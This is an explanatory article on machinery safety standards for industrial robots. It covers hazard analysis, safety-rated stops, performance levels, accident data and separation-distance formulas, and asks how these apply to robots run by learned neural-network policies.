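# Machinery safety standards as a model for protecting people from robots with learned behaviour

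## What do machinery safety standards require of a robot that works near people?

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, with three or more axes of movement, that factories and warehouses use to handle goods and tools. The largest can lift a car body, and a person in the path of one has little chance of getting clear. Machinery safety standards are published technical rules that manufacturers and plant owners follow to prevent injuries. They call for a written hazard analysis that identifies the ways a machine can hurt people, with an estimate of each risk and a decision on how to reduce it. They also set requirements for the resulting protections, such as fences, gates that stop the robot when opened, scanners that detect an approaching person, and limits on speed and force.

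Engineers developed these rules for robots that repeat a program somebody wrote and checked. In some robots, a trained neural network now chooses the movements from camera images, and nobody can list those movements beforehand. Whether the established protections still work around such a robot depends a good deal on which parts of the machine they rely on.

### How the standards fit together

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) arranges its machinery safety standards in three tiers, described in ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010). Type-A standards give principles for all machinery. Type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as safety distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as two-hand controls. Type-C standards give detailed requirements for one group of machines, which take precedence where they differ from the general rules.

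ISO 12100 is a type A standard. It supplies the method of hazard analysis, under the name risk assessment, and underpins all the standards tied to European machinery law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*. ISO 13849-1 is type B and covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly when needed. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers functional safety for electronic safety systems in any industry, including chemical plants. It grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and ISO 13849-1 takes its definition of those levels from IEC 61508.

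The type-C standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) classes as "partly completed machinery" because an arm without a tool or a job is not yet a usable machine. Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO group that revised the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that an application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the workpieces and the task program. Because the task program is included, an integrator (the firm that builds the cell) assesses what the robot will do as part of the safety assessment. This is easy to overlook when the program is a fixed file.

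All of these documents are voluntary, but they can gain legal effect through European law, which sets broad safety requirements for machinery. As IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* describes, once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another route but must then demonstrate for itself that the machine meets those requirements. The Machinery Directive is the applicable law until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it.

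The United States has no federal rule specifically for robots. Its workplace safety agency, OSHA, applies general rules on machine guarding and the employer's general duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. An industry standard can serve as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. Much of the remaining obligation to meet standards comes from contracts. A factory that orders a robot cell can write ISO 10218, or its American version R15.06, into the purchase order, and the supplier must then comply even if the law doesn't require it.

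### One palletising robot, step by step

For example, a robot might stack boxes on pallets inside a fence at the end of a packing line. A conveyor brings the boxes in, a worker enters through a gate to clear jams, and a forklift collects full pallets through an opening on the far side. ISO 12100 requires the designer to set the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so, repeating these steps as often as necessary.

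The 2010 edition remains the reference. A draft revision dated October 2025 (ISO, 2025) described the same sequence at greater length but was voted down. The disagreements that followed were about guards for moving transmission parts and the term "tolerable risk", which EU machinery law does not use. They did not concern the order of the steps. A third draft went out for public comment on 1 August 2026.

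To set the limits, the designer writes down what the machine is for and where its use ends. For the palletiser, the limits include the heaviest box it will lift, how far its arm reaches, how many years it should last and how often it needs service. They also cover people, including trained operators, maintenance staff, and visitors who know nothing about the robot. The designer must include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is what people predictably do even though the instructions forbid it. ISO's draft lists examples, including taking the "path of least resistance" and yielding to pressure to keep the machine running. The analysis excludes misuse that nobody could readily predict.

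The designer must then identify hazards in every phase of the machine's life and every task that brings a person near it. Normal stacking is the easiest case because the fence keeps everyone out. The harder cases are teaching the robot new positions, clearing a jam, changing the gripper and restarting after an unplanned stop. For example, a box may slip and halt the line, and the robot may resume while the worker who went in to free the box is between the arm and the fence. The designer also has to consider malfunctions caused by a failed component, a dip in the power supply, a software error or a box of the wrong size. If a suction gripper loses vacuum mid-swing, fifteen kilograms of tinned food flies off the arm at speed.

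The next step is to estimate each hazard's risk, which ISO defines as a combination of how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. Probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid or limit the harm. For the worker caught against the fence, severity is high and escape is unlikely, but exposure is low if jams are rare. Most of these estimates are judgements expressed in words, because few companies have good enough data to use numbers. ISO's draft adds that a clean accident record, or the lack of any record, is no reason to presume the risk is low, which matters for any new kind of machine.

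Evaluation is the decision on whether that risk needs reducing. If it does, the designer has to apply remedies in a fixed order.

Safer design comes first because only it can remove a hazard altogether. The designer of the palletiser could widen the gap between arm and fence so that nobody can be crushed there, choose a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails, or move the stretch of conveyor that tends to jam outside the fence. Guards and protective devices come second and address the remaining hazards. They include the fence itself, a switch that halts the robot when the gate opens, and a light curtain across the pallet opening that distinguishes a pallet from a person. Information for users, such as warning signs, a handbook and training, comes last, and ISO does not accept it as a substitute for the other two. Design ranks above the other steps because a change such as a wider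 gap is permanent, whereas experience has shown that even good safeguards can fail or workers can defeat them, and that people do not always follow instructions.

After adding each protective measure, the designer checks whether it has created a new hazard. For example, if opening a gate stops the line for ten minutes, workers have a reason to tape down the gate's switch so that the line keeps running. The draft treats that incentive as part of the risk to estimate.

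### Safety functions and how reliable they must be

The gate switch is part of a safety function, which is meant to bring about or keep a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. For most industrial robots, the safe state is standing still. ISO 12100 defines a safety function more briefly as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk, which is a useful test. The gate switch belongs to a safety function because the next person through the gate may be hurt if it fails, whereas a failure of the conveyor's box counter only affects production.

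The current edition of ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) treats everything that carries out such a function as one chain. The chain begins where the signal arises, here at the switch on the gate, and ends at the contacts that cut power to the motors. The whole chain gets a performance level (PL), a grade from a to e that corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when it should. PL a, the lowest grade, means at least one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours but fewer than one in 10,000, according to the component maker IDEC.

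PL d, the most common grade for robots, corresponds to at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so a PL d function that runs day and night fails dangerously less than once in about 114 years on average. A company with a thousand such functions would have roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year. Such a failure injures nobody until there is a demand, meaning that the function has to act, for example because somebody opens a safety gate while the robot is moving. Designers therefore try to make the equipment detect its own faults before the next demand, and they duplicate parts so that one broken switch does not disable the stop.

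An annex to ISO 13849-1 offers designers a method for choosing which grade to aim for. The designer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people enter the danger zone seldom or often, and whether they could get out of the way. For the palletiser's gate, the answers "serious", "seldom" and "hardly" lead to PL d. ISO concedes that any such method gives varying results because the criteria are subjective. For robot cells, the type-C standard leaves less room for disagreement by setting defaults. According to a table from IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 sets a default of PL d for a protective stop, which a device such as a gate switch or scanner triggers automatically, and PL c for an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. The lower default for the emergency stop makes sense because the button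 is a back-up and already depends on somebody noticing the danger in time.

The performance level applies only to the protection, not to how well the robot does its job. A box-stacking robot that drops one box in every fifty can work behind a PL d gate without affecting the gate's rating.

The electronics that carry out safety functions are usually separate from the controller that runs the task, or at least isolated from it inside the same cabinet. ISO 13849-1 allows the safety-related parts to be either separate from the machine's control system or an integral part of it. Everything inside the safety function, including the software, has to meet the demands of its performance level, so engineers want as little in there as possible. Task programs are long and change often. A plant may alter its stacking pattern every week, and if the pattern shared its code with the gate stop, each change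 would require the safety case to be reviewed again. A single crash in a shared controller could also send the arm the wrong way and disable the function that should have stopped it.

ISO 12100 has required designers to identify where safety functions are not separated from other machine functions, and how far people can access them. IBF Solutions reports that the third draft drops this passage. That seems unfortunate, because robots' task software is becoming much larger and harder to inspect.

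### What changed in 2025

The February 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was the first since 2011 and took nearly eight years to complete, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Much of the revision states explicitly what careful readers of the old text had to infer, most clearly about safety functions. The 2011 edition required only a few from the robot, while the new one requires more than 20, by Nelson Shea's count, and every manufacturer has gaps to fill. The required functions include monitored limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance. Nelson Shea expected the old edition to lapse in the spring of 2027.

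The revision also sorts robots into two classes, so that small, weak machines don't need the same safety electronics as large ones. Jacek Taczała, who manages industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons (about the weight of a five-kilogram bag) and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these is in Class II. The class depends on the most the arm could do without its safety functions, so a powerful arm that software limits to a low speed is still Class II, because the software could fail.

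The revised standard covers cybersecurity for the first time, but only where it affects safety. For example, someone who can change a speed limit over the network can defeat it without touching the robot. The revision also absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. ISO dropped the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation", reasoning that only an application can be collaborative. Even a gentle arm may be dangerous if it is holding a knife rather than a foam block.

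The standards recognise four ways for a person and a robot to share a workspace:

- Monitored standstill, which older texts call a safety-rated monitored stop: the robot stays powered but stands still, and a safety function checks that it does not move.
- Hand-guided control: a person steers the arm directly by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows or stops so that, while moving, it never comes closer to a person than a calculated distance.
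- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch a person, but any contact stays below set limits of force and pressure.

ISO 10218 is written for industrial workplaces where the public has no access and everyone present is a working adult. In its outline of part 2, ISO (2025) excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, medical uses, and the hazards created by the movement of a platform that carries a robot arm. The standard can therefore cover what a humanoid in a warehouse does with its arms, but not its walking or falling over.

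### From taught programs to learned policies

The palletiser runs a taught program. An engineer moves the arm to each position with a handheld control, stores the points, sets the speeds and plays the sequence back slowly before letting it run. Sensors may shift a point by a few centimetres or choose between branches that the engineer also wrote. Anyone can open the program file and read where the arm will go.

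A learned policy replaces that file with a trained neural network that turns sensor readings, and often a spoken or written instruction, into movements. The type that has drawn the most attention is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cans in the blue crate" and outputs actions for the robot. Developers train it largely on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. While the robot works, the model repeatedly takes in the latest images, computes the next short stretch of movement and sends it to the motors' controllers, anywhere from a few times to a couple of hundred times a second.

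The network is also a file, but it consists of numbers, often billions of them, and no engineer can read a path from it. The robot generates its path as it works, so the arm may take a different route if someone moves the crate, changes the lighting or rewords the instruction. People want such robots because they can adapt in this way. A taught palletiser will drop a crushed box or stop, while a learned one may find another grip, and its elbow may swing somewhere no one has seen it go before.

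Most industrial robots still run taught programs. Warehouse arms that pick mixed goods out of bins were among the first to use learned control commercially, mainly to decide where to grip. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 drew wide attention to vision-language-action models, running on a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. Physical Intelligence followed in 2024 with π0, which folds laundry and clears tables using several makes of arm. In 2025, Figure put its Helix model on two-legged humanoids, and Google DeepMind showed Gemini Robotics on two-armed bench robots and on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. Skild AI, which develops a single model for both humanoids and arms, raised $1.4 billion in one funding round, according to The Robot Report.

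Standards committees have begun to address machine learning, but so far they have given designers little guidance. ISO's rejected 2025 draft would have added the type of training data to the limits a designer sets at the start, and "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the list of malfunctions. The second addition fits a system that keeps learning after installation better than a policy that stays fixed once training ends, though a fixed policy can still behave in ways its owner doesn't expect. The draft refers readers to ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report on machine learning in machinery. According to the summary in AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021), that report applies to systems "designed to act within specific limits" and excludes those designed to go beyond them with unpredictable effects. The limits of a robot that stacks one size of box can be written on a page,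 but if a robot takes spoken requests, the integrator has to decide what its limits are before the hazard analysis can begin.

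## What does a safety-rated stop do, and how well have stops protected workers?

A safety-rated stop halts a robot when a person comes too close, using equipment reliable enough for a safety function. In the palletising cell, for example, a laser scanner could guard the opening where the forklift collects full pallets. The scanner sweeps its beam over the floor at shin height, and the robot stops if a worker walks in to pick up a dropped box.

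### From the scanner to a standstill

The scanner sweeps pulses of infrared light across the floor with a rotating mirror and calculates distances from the time each pulse takes to return. An engineer has stored the outline of a protective field in its memory. If an object lies inside that outline for a set number of sweeps, usually at least two so that drifting dust doesn't halt the line, the scanner switches off its two outputs. This takes about a tenth of a second. Both outputs carry a voltage while the field is clear, and the robot stops if that voltage disappears. A cut cable or a dead power supply therefore stops the robot just as a worker in the field does.

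Both wires run to a safety controller, a small computer that does little besides monitor signals like these and trigger stops. As soon as either signal drops, the controller sends a stop signal to the robot, also over two wires. It needs no information about which box the arm is holding or where the arm was going.

The drives (the power electronics in the robot's cabinet that feed the motors) then slow the arm by making the motors work against its movement. A small arm may stop in a fraction of a second, while a large, fully extended arm with a heavy load may need a second or more. If the arm slows too little, a monitoring circuit cuts the power. Once the arm is at rest, springs close a mechanical brake on each joint. The brakes need current to stay open, so they also close in a power cut. The braking time helps determine how far out the protective field must reach, so ISO prescribes in a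 binding annex how manufacturers measure stopping time and distance.

When the worker leaves with the box, the field is clear again, but the robot may still have to stay stopped. A narrow field across the opening detects a person walking through it but not one who has already passed it and is standing beside the pallet. In such a cell, the stop has to hold until somebody presses a reset button. The button belongs outside the cell, where nobody inside can reach it and the person pressing it can see the whole floor. The reset only releases the interlock, and a separate command starts the robot. An automatic restart is acceptable only if the sensors cover every place where a person could stand.

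### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0: the power to the motors goes off at once, and the brakes bring the arm to rest.
- Category 1: the drives bring the arm to a controlled halt, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the drives bring the arm to a controlled halt, and the power stays on.

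The stop at the palletiser was category 1. A category 0 stop is the simplest because it doesn't depend on a working drive, but the arm leaves its programmed path, the brakes wear, and a gripper that needs power may drop its load. A robot that needs power to stay upright may fall over. A category 1 stop avoids most of these problems as long as the drives work. If they don't, the monitoring circuit triggers a category 0 stop. A category 2 stop leaves powered motors next to a person, so a safety function has to check that the arm stays still.

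### Protective, emergency and normal stops

A protective stop and an emergency stop can halt the same arm in the same way, but they have different purposes. Protective stops occur many times a day in ordinary work. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes data standards for machines, quotes the definition in ISO 10218, under which a protective stop "retains the programme logic to facilitate a restart", so the palletiser can carry on with a half-built layer of boxes. An emergency stop is for problems that the other protections haven't dealt with. It has to be category 0 or 1, and the red button stays in until somebody releases it by hand.

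IBF Solutions reports that ISO 10218-2:2025 sets a default of PL d for a protective stop, with SIL 2 accepted as an alternative, and PL c for an emergency stop, with SIL 1 accepted. The previous edition set PL d for all safety functions. In continuous operation, a PL c function fails dangerously once in 38 to 114 years on average. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing the new values as informative, but the contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) marks it as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it.

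The new edition also includes a normal stop, which halts the robot without making it drop what it is holding, for example at the end of a shift. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment* (2020), an early draft of part 1, listed only the emergency and protective stops. According to IBF Solutions, the normal stop is meant partly to discourage people from using the emergency button as an off switch.

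### Standing still under power

A worker who loads parts by hand needs the robot to stop often and start again quickly. If someone clips a new part into a welding fixture every 40 seconds, the robot has to stop about 3,600 times in a 40-hour week. Cutting the power each time would wear the brakes and add a delay to every cycle.

Monitored standstill, which older texts call a safety-rated monitored stop, avoids this. The robot makes a category 2 stop, and sensors in its joints measure their angles. If any joint moves by more than a small tolerance, the safety function cuts the power. When the worker leaves the detection field, the robot can resume at once from where it stopped, provided that the field covers the whole loading area.

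ISO's 2025 edition moves the safety-rated stop from the clause on collaborative applications to the general safety functions, alongside speed monitoring and restart interlocks. The move makes sense because a robot that stands still whenever someone is near isn't really sharing the work, and the function is just as useful in a fenced cell with a loading hatch.

European law already allowed such a stop. Under the Machinery Directive, an "operational stop" can leave the motors powered if the machine monitors and maintains the standstill. A table in *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the edition of part 1 published by the Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing, matches that requirement to the clause on protective stops.

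*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) describes a Korean production line where monitored standstill would suit the work. A worker loads smartphone camera modules less than two metres from a robot, with no barrier between them. In its hazard analysis, the company found 27 hazards and judged that 20 needed immediate measures. The study's example of such a measure is personal protective equipment, and the worker wears a helmet, goggles and earplugs. These would do little to protect the worker if the arm started while a hand was in the loading station, which is what monitored standstill guards against.

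### Duplicated channels and self-tests

If a stop depends on a single relay and the relay's contacts weld together, the motors keep running after the stop signal arrives. Nobody notices the fault until a person enters the scanner's field. Designers guard against this with two channels, each able to stop the robot alone. The scanner has two outputs, the safety controller has two processors that compare results, and the drive has two separate ways to remove power from the motors. In ISO 13849-1, a structure in which no single fault disables the function is "category 3", which is unrelated to the stop categories.

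Two channels are of little use if one can fail unnoticed, because the robot can then run for years on the other alone. The equipment therefore tests itself. The scanner switches each output off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for the robot to react, and checks that the voltage drops. It tests the two outputs at different moments, so a short circuit between the wires shows up as a pulse on the wrong one. Where relays switch the motor power, each has a second contact linked mechanically to the main one, and the controller blocks a restart if that contact shows the relay hasn't opened. The first fault then interrupts production but leaves the worker protected.

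A rough calculation shows how much the second channel adds. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 57 years. One channel alone would be in the range of PL c. With two channels, suppose that tests every eight hours (T) find any fault. One or the other channel fails at a rate of 2λ. An average of T/2 then passes before the next test, and the chance that the remaining channel fails in that time is λT/2. The pair therefore fails at a rate of 2λ × λT/2 = λ²T, or about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ dangerous failures per hour.

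That figure is far too optimistic, because it assumes that the channels fail independently. A voltage surge, a flooded cabinet or a programming error present in both processors can disable both channels at once. If just 2 percent of dangerous faults affect both channels, they cause 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, over a thousand times more than independent faults do. Engineers therefore often route the two cables separately or combine switches that work on different principles.

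The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required the category 3 structure. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) describes two alternatives. It is an interview with two safety specialists at KEBA, a maker of industrial controls, published a year before the new edition. A designer could instead reach SIL 2 either with hardware that tolerates one fault or with a calculated rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The second route doesn't specify a number of channels, and the specialists wondered whether single-channel designs would follow. The limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 258 years, which is a respectable rate, but the calculation is only as good as its component data. A second channel also helps against faults left out of the calculation.

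### Deaths and injuries

On 25 January 1979, an automated storage system at a Ford plant in Michigan had an inventory problem, and Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into the rack to fetch parts by hand. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind. The robot kept working, and no one found him for half an hour. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) calls this the first robot-related death in the country. Neither account mentions any device that could have detected a person in the machine's path.

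Two more deaths followed within about five years, and in both cases a working safeguard was in place. In Japan in 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. According to Posch, he then accidentally activated the arm he had come to repair, and his colleagues didn't know how to switch it off.

In 1984, a 34-year-old operator of a die-casting machine in the United States crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor instead of using the gate, which would have stopped the robot. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole, according to OSHA's *Robotics*. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, described his death as the country's "first publicly documented" robot-related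 fatality, although Williams had died in 1979.

For later years, Layne, of the US government's occupational safety institute, NIOSH, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for "robot" and related words, read each case, and found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them, and in 32 cases a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. At least 24 deaths, or 59 percent, happened during maintenance. The true share may be higher, because many of the older descriptions were brief. In the second half of the period, when the descriptions were fuller, it was 73 percent. Of the 17 cases that described the maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

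Layne also summarises several investigations. One worker died when an accidentally tripped light sensor set a robotic platform moving. Another had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began an automatic cycle. A third was pulling debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated. In each case the machine still had power and nobody had locked it out, which means switching it off and padlocking the switch so that it can't restart.

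Layne doesn't report how many of the 41 victims had bypassed a safeguard or worked where there was none. About a quarter of the descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain, but that doesn't establish whether it was working. The total is also uncertain. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reported an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more over a shorter period. Layne believes the later search missed some cases, and neither the census nor the profession has a settled definition of a robot.

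Non-fatal injuries follow a somewhat different pattern. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs. A scanner at shin height can't detect a hand that reaches over its beam. The reports leave out states that run their own safety agencies, including Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count.

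*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and covers the largest American set of cases, 1,076 claims. Of these, 85 percent involved a week or less off work. Six workers never became fit for any job again, and their claims made up nearly half of the total cost. Many of the injuries had little to do with a moving robot, since 21 percent came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and 11 percent from falls and slips. The robot was definitely powered in only about half the claims. The researchers could confirm that there was a cage in 14 percent of cases and that there was none in 31 percent, but the descriptions of the remaining 55 percent had too little detail to tell.

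South Korean data come closest to showing how often people get past the protections. Lee and colleagues examined 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 and found that 43 percent happened during maintenance and 11 percent during installation or preparation. The other 46 percent happened while the robot was operating, during abnormal tasks such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the machine. They attribute 148 accidents, or 40 percent, to "access to dangerous places or parts", a category that doesn't distinguish workers who defeated a gate from workers whose robot had no gate.

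Lee and colleagues classify these accidents as unsafe behaviour and trace many of them to haste, fatigue and stress. That may well be right, but under ISO 12100 the designer would also be partly responsible, because designers have to foresee that hurried people take short cuts.

In November 2023, a robot much like the palletiser killed a robotics company worker in South Korea. He was inspecting the sensor of the robot, which stacked boxes of peppers, when it crushed him after apparently failing to distinguish him from a box, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023). If that account is correct, the sensor that found the boxes did not protect a person within the arm's reach. Keeping the arm still during the inspection required a separate safety function or a locked power switch.

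### Counts without hours of exposure

None of these studies measures how many hours people spent near robots, so none can give a risk per hour. Layne links 24 deaths to maintenance and counts 17 others. If maintenance made up a tenth of the hours people spent within reach of robots, it was about 13 times as deadly per hour as other work. If it made up half, it was only 1.4 times as deadly. A high share of deaths during maintenance can even be a sign that fences work, because a fence that prevented every death during normal production would leave only the deaths that happen when people have to go inside.

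Trends are just as hard to interpret. Layne's count stayed between seven and nine deaths in each five- or six-year period, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. That suggests a falling risk per robot, but the installation figures are global, and a robot that nobody approaches adds no exposure. The death counts are also so small that chance could hide a real change. Nine deaths in a period are compatible with a true average from about four to 17.

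In Ohio, robot-related claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, and major robot standards did appear during that period, in 2006, 2011 and 2016. But Ohio also lost more than a quarter of its factory jobs over those years, and the researchers couldn't calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The claims therefore can't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to the standards.

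The counts are more useful for showing when stops leave workers unprotected. OSHA had long warned that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing and setup, and the American deaths and Korean accidents fit that warning. In the deaths that investigators described in detail, people typically reached a powered robot by a route that triggered no stop, or the robot started up while they were beside it. Investigators didn't describe any case in which a scanner detected someone and the stop then failed. A few detailed cases can't establish how rare such failures are, so they are weak evidence that the electronics work well. They more strongly support giving locked power switches and careful restart rules as much attention as the stop itself.

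Nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional robots, and it omits the cases where a stop worked, because unhurt workers don't file claims. Many safety controllers already log their stops. If plants published those logs with operating hours and injuries, researchers could calculate how often workers are hurt when a stop is needed, both for conventional robots and for those with learned behaviour.

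## How far must a robot stay from a person, and when may it touch one?

A stop protects a worker only if the robot is at rest before the worker reaches it. Speed and separation monitoring therefore uses a protective separation distance, which ISO defines as the smallest permitted gap between a person in a shared workspace and any moving part of the robot that could hurt them. This distance can be fixed, like the outline stored in a laser scanner, or vary with the robot's speed. Power and force limiting allows contact, so it needs limits on force and pressure instead of a minimum distance.

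The distance formula comes from ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares that document with the new ISO 10218-2 and finds the formula in an annex that is now binding. The contact limits are in a separate annex that only gives guidance, although the main text refers designers to it. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission listed the 2025 edition in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so following it now brings a presumption of conformity.

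### Adding up the distance

Suppose a worker walks straight towards an arm that is swinging straight towards the worker. The designer adds up the following:

- **The person's travel.** The worker keeps walking at speed vₕ during the reaction time Tᵣ, in which the scanner, safety controller and drives respond, and during the stopping time Tₛ. That comes to vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ).
- **The robot's travel before braking.** Until the brakes act, the arm continues at its speed vᵣ and covers vᵣTᵣ.
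- **The braking distance.** Under constant braking, the arm's average speed is half its initial speed, so it covers vᵣTₛ/2.
- **The intrusion allowance, C.** A person can get some way past the edge of a sensor's field before the sensor responds, for example by leaning over the beam.
- **The position errors.** The sensor may misjudge where the person is (Zₚ), and the robot may not be exactly where its controller has it (Zᵣ).

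The whole formula is S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + vᵣTₛ/2 + C + Zₚ + Zᵣ.

Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. The worker walks at 1.6 m/s, and the allowance and errors total 0.16 metres. If the arm had already slowed to 0.25 m/s, the same braking would stop it in 0.075 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.28 m |
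| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Allowance and errors | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
| Total (rounded) | 1.05 m | 0.47 m |

The worker's walking makes up about 60 percent of the first total. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the worker and the robot both keep moving. Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed cuts the distance by only a little over half, since the worker doesn't slow down and the allowances stay the same.

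ISO 13855, the type-B standard for positioning safeguards, gives the same result. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the 2024 edition requires designers to include any movement of the hazard towards the person after detection. Pilz, a safety equipment maker, calculates this movement as the robot's starting speed multiplied by the total response time, minus the distance saved by braking. In the example, this is 1 × 0.4 − ½ × 3.33 × 0.3², or 0.25 metres, which equals the sum of the robot's two movements in the table. Another term covers a robot that is still speeding up when the sensor detects someone.

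*Safety design process for collaborative robots* (Malm, 2022), a guide from the Finnish research centre VTT, advises designers to use the robot's actual speed in the distance calculation only if a sufficiently reliable safety function monitors it, and otherwise to assume the maximum speed. Likewise, unless such a function monitors the arm's position, they should assume that the arm is fully extended.

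A walking robot makes both values harder to determine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the ISO 13855 formula to a humanoid behind a light curtain. The stopping time depends on the robot's balance and its position in its stride, and the robot may walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The researchers limited the robot's speed and permitted positions, and they present the distance they calculated as a worst-case estimate rather than a certified value.

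### Walking, reaching, running and crawling

ISO 13855 sets the walking speed at 1.6 m/s, or about 5.8 kilometres an hour, and the speed of a hand or arm at 2 m/s. The higher speed matters mainly close to the machine. According to Pilz, if a calculation with 2 m/s gives more than 0.50 metres, the designer may repeat it with 1.6 m/s, but the final distance must still be at least 0.50 metres. In the slower example above, a sensor that guards against reaching hands would need a distance of 0.50 metres instead of 0.47.

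Researchers sometimes assume that people move more slowly than the standard walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed that a person near a small robot arm moves at 0.8 m/s, because the workspace was small. With the paper's other values and constant braking, the required distance is about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 metres at the standard walking speed. The lower speed may be reasonable in a laboratory, but a factory designer using it would have to justify departing from the standard.

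Running people are the more serious problem. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 based its speeds on long practical experience and did not cover running, jumping or falling. If somebody ran at 3 m/s towards the arm in the first example and the sensor detected them at 1.05 metres, they would collide with the arm about 0.28 seconds later, while it was still moving at roughly 0.4 m/s. A designer who expects people to run, perhaps because the cell is beside an emergency exit, must provide a longer distance or a barrier.

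Reaching is easier to account for. According to Malm, who used the 2010 edition, a light curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick requires an allowance of 128 millimetres. Adding 32 millimetres for position errors gives the 0.16 metres in the example. A scanner near the floor needs a much larger allowance, because someone standing outside its field can lean in over it. This allowance is 1.2 metres minus 0.4 times the height of the field, and never less than 0.85 metres. For a scanner 20 centimetres above the floor, it is 1.12 metres, which would raise the total in the first example from 1.05 to about 2.04 metres. Pilz reports that the 2024 edition makes these allowances more complex, so designers can't simply carry over the old figures.

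Mounting the detection field higher shortens the allowance but leaves more room beneath the field. Under the 2010 edition, designers had to consider people crawling below any field more than 300 millimetres from the floor. A technician who crouches to retrieve a screw can get under such a field without meaning to bypass it. A camera could in principle avoid this trade-off by locating the whole body, but a learned detector would first have to be reliable enough to be used to trigger the stop.

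### Floor space and lost output

These distances take up a lot of floor space. Malm gives usual robot stopping times of 0.4 to 1.25 seconds. With a light curtain and a reach allowance of 0.85 metres, the separation is 1.59 to 2.95 metres from the farthest point the arm can reach. For an arm with a reach of 1.3 metres that people can approach from every side, the protected circle covers roughly 26 to 57 square metres. A fence can stand much closer to the arm because people can't walk through it.

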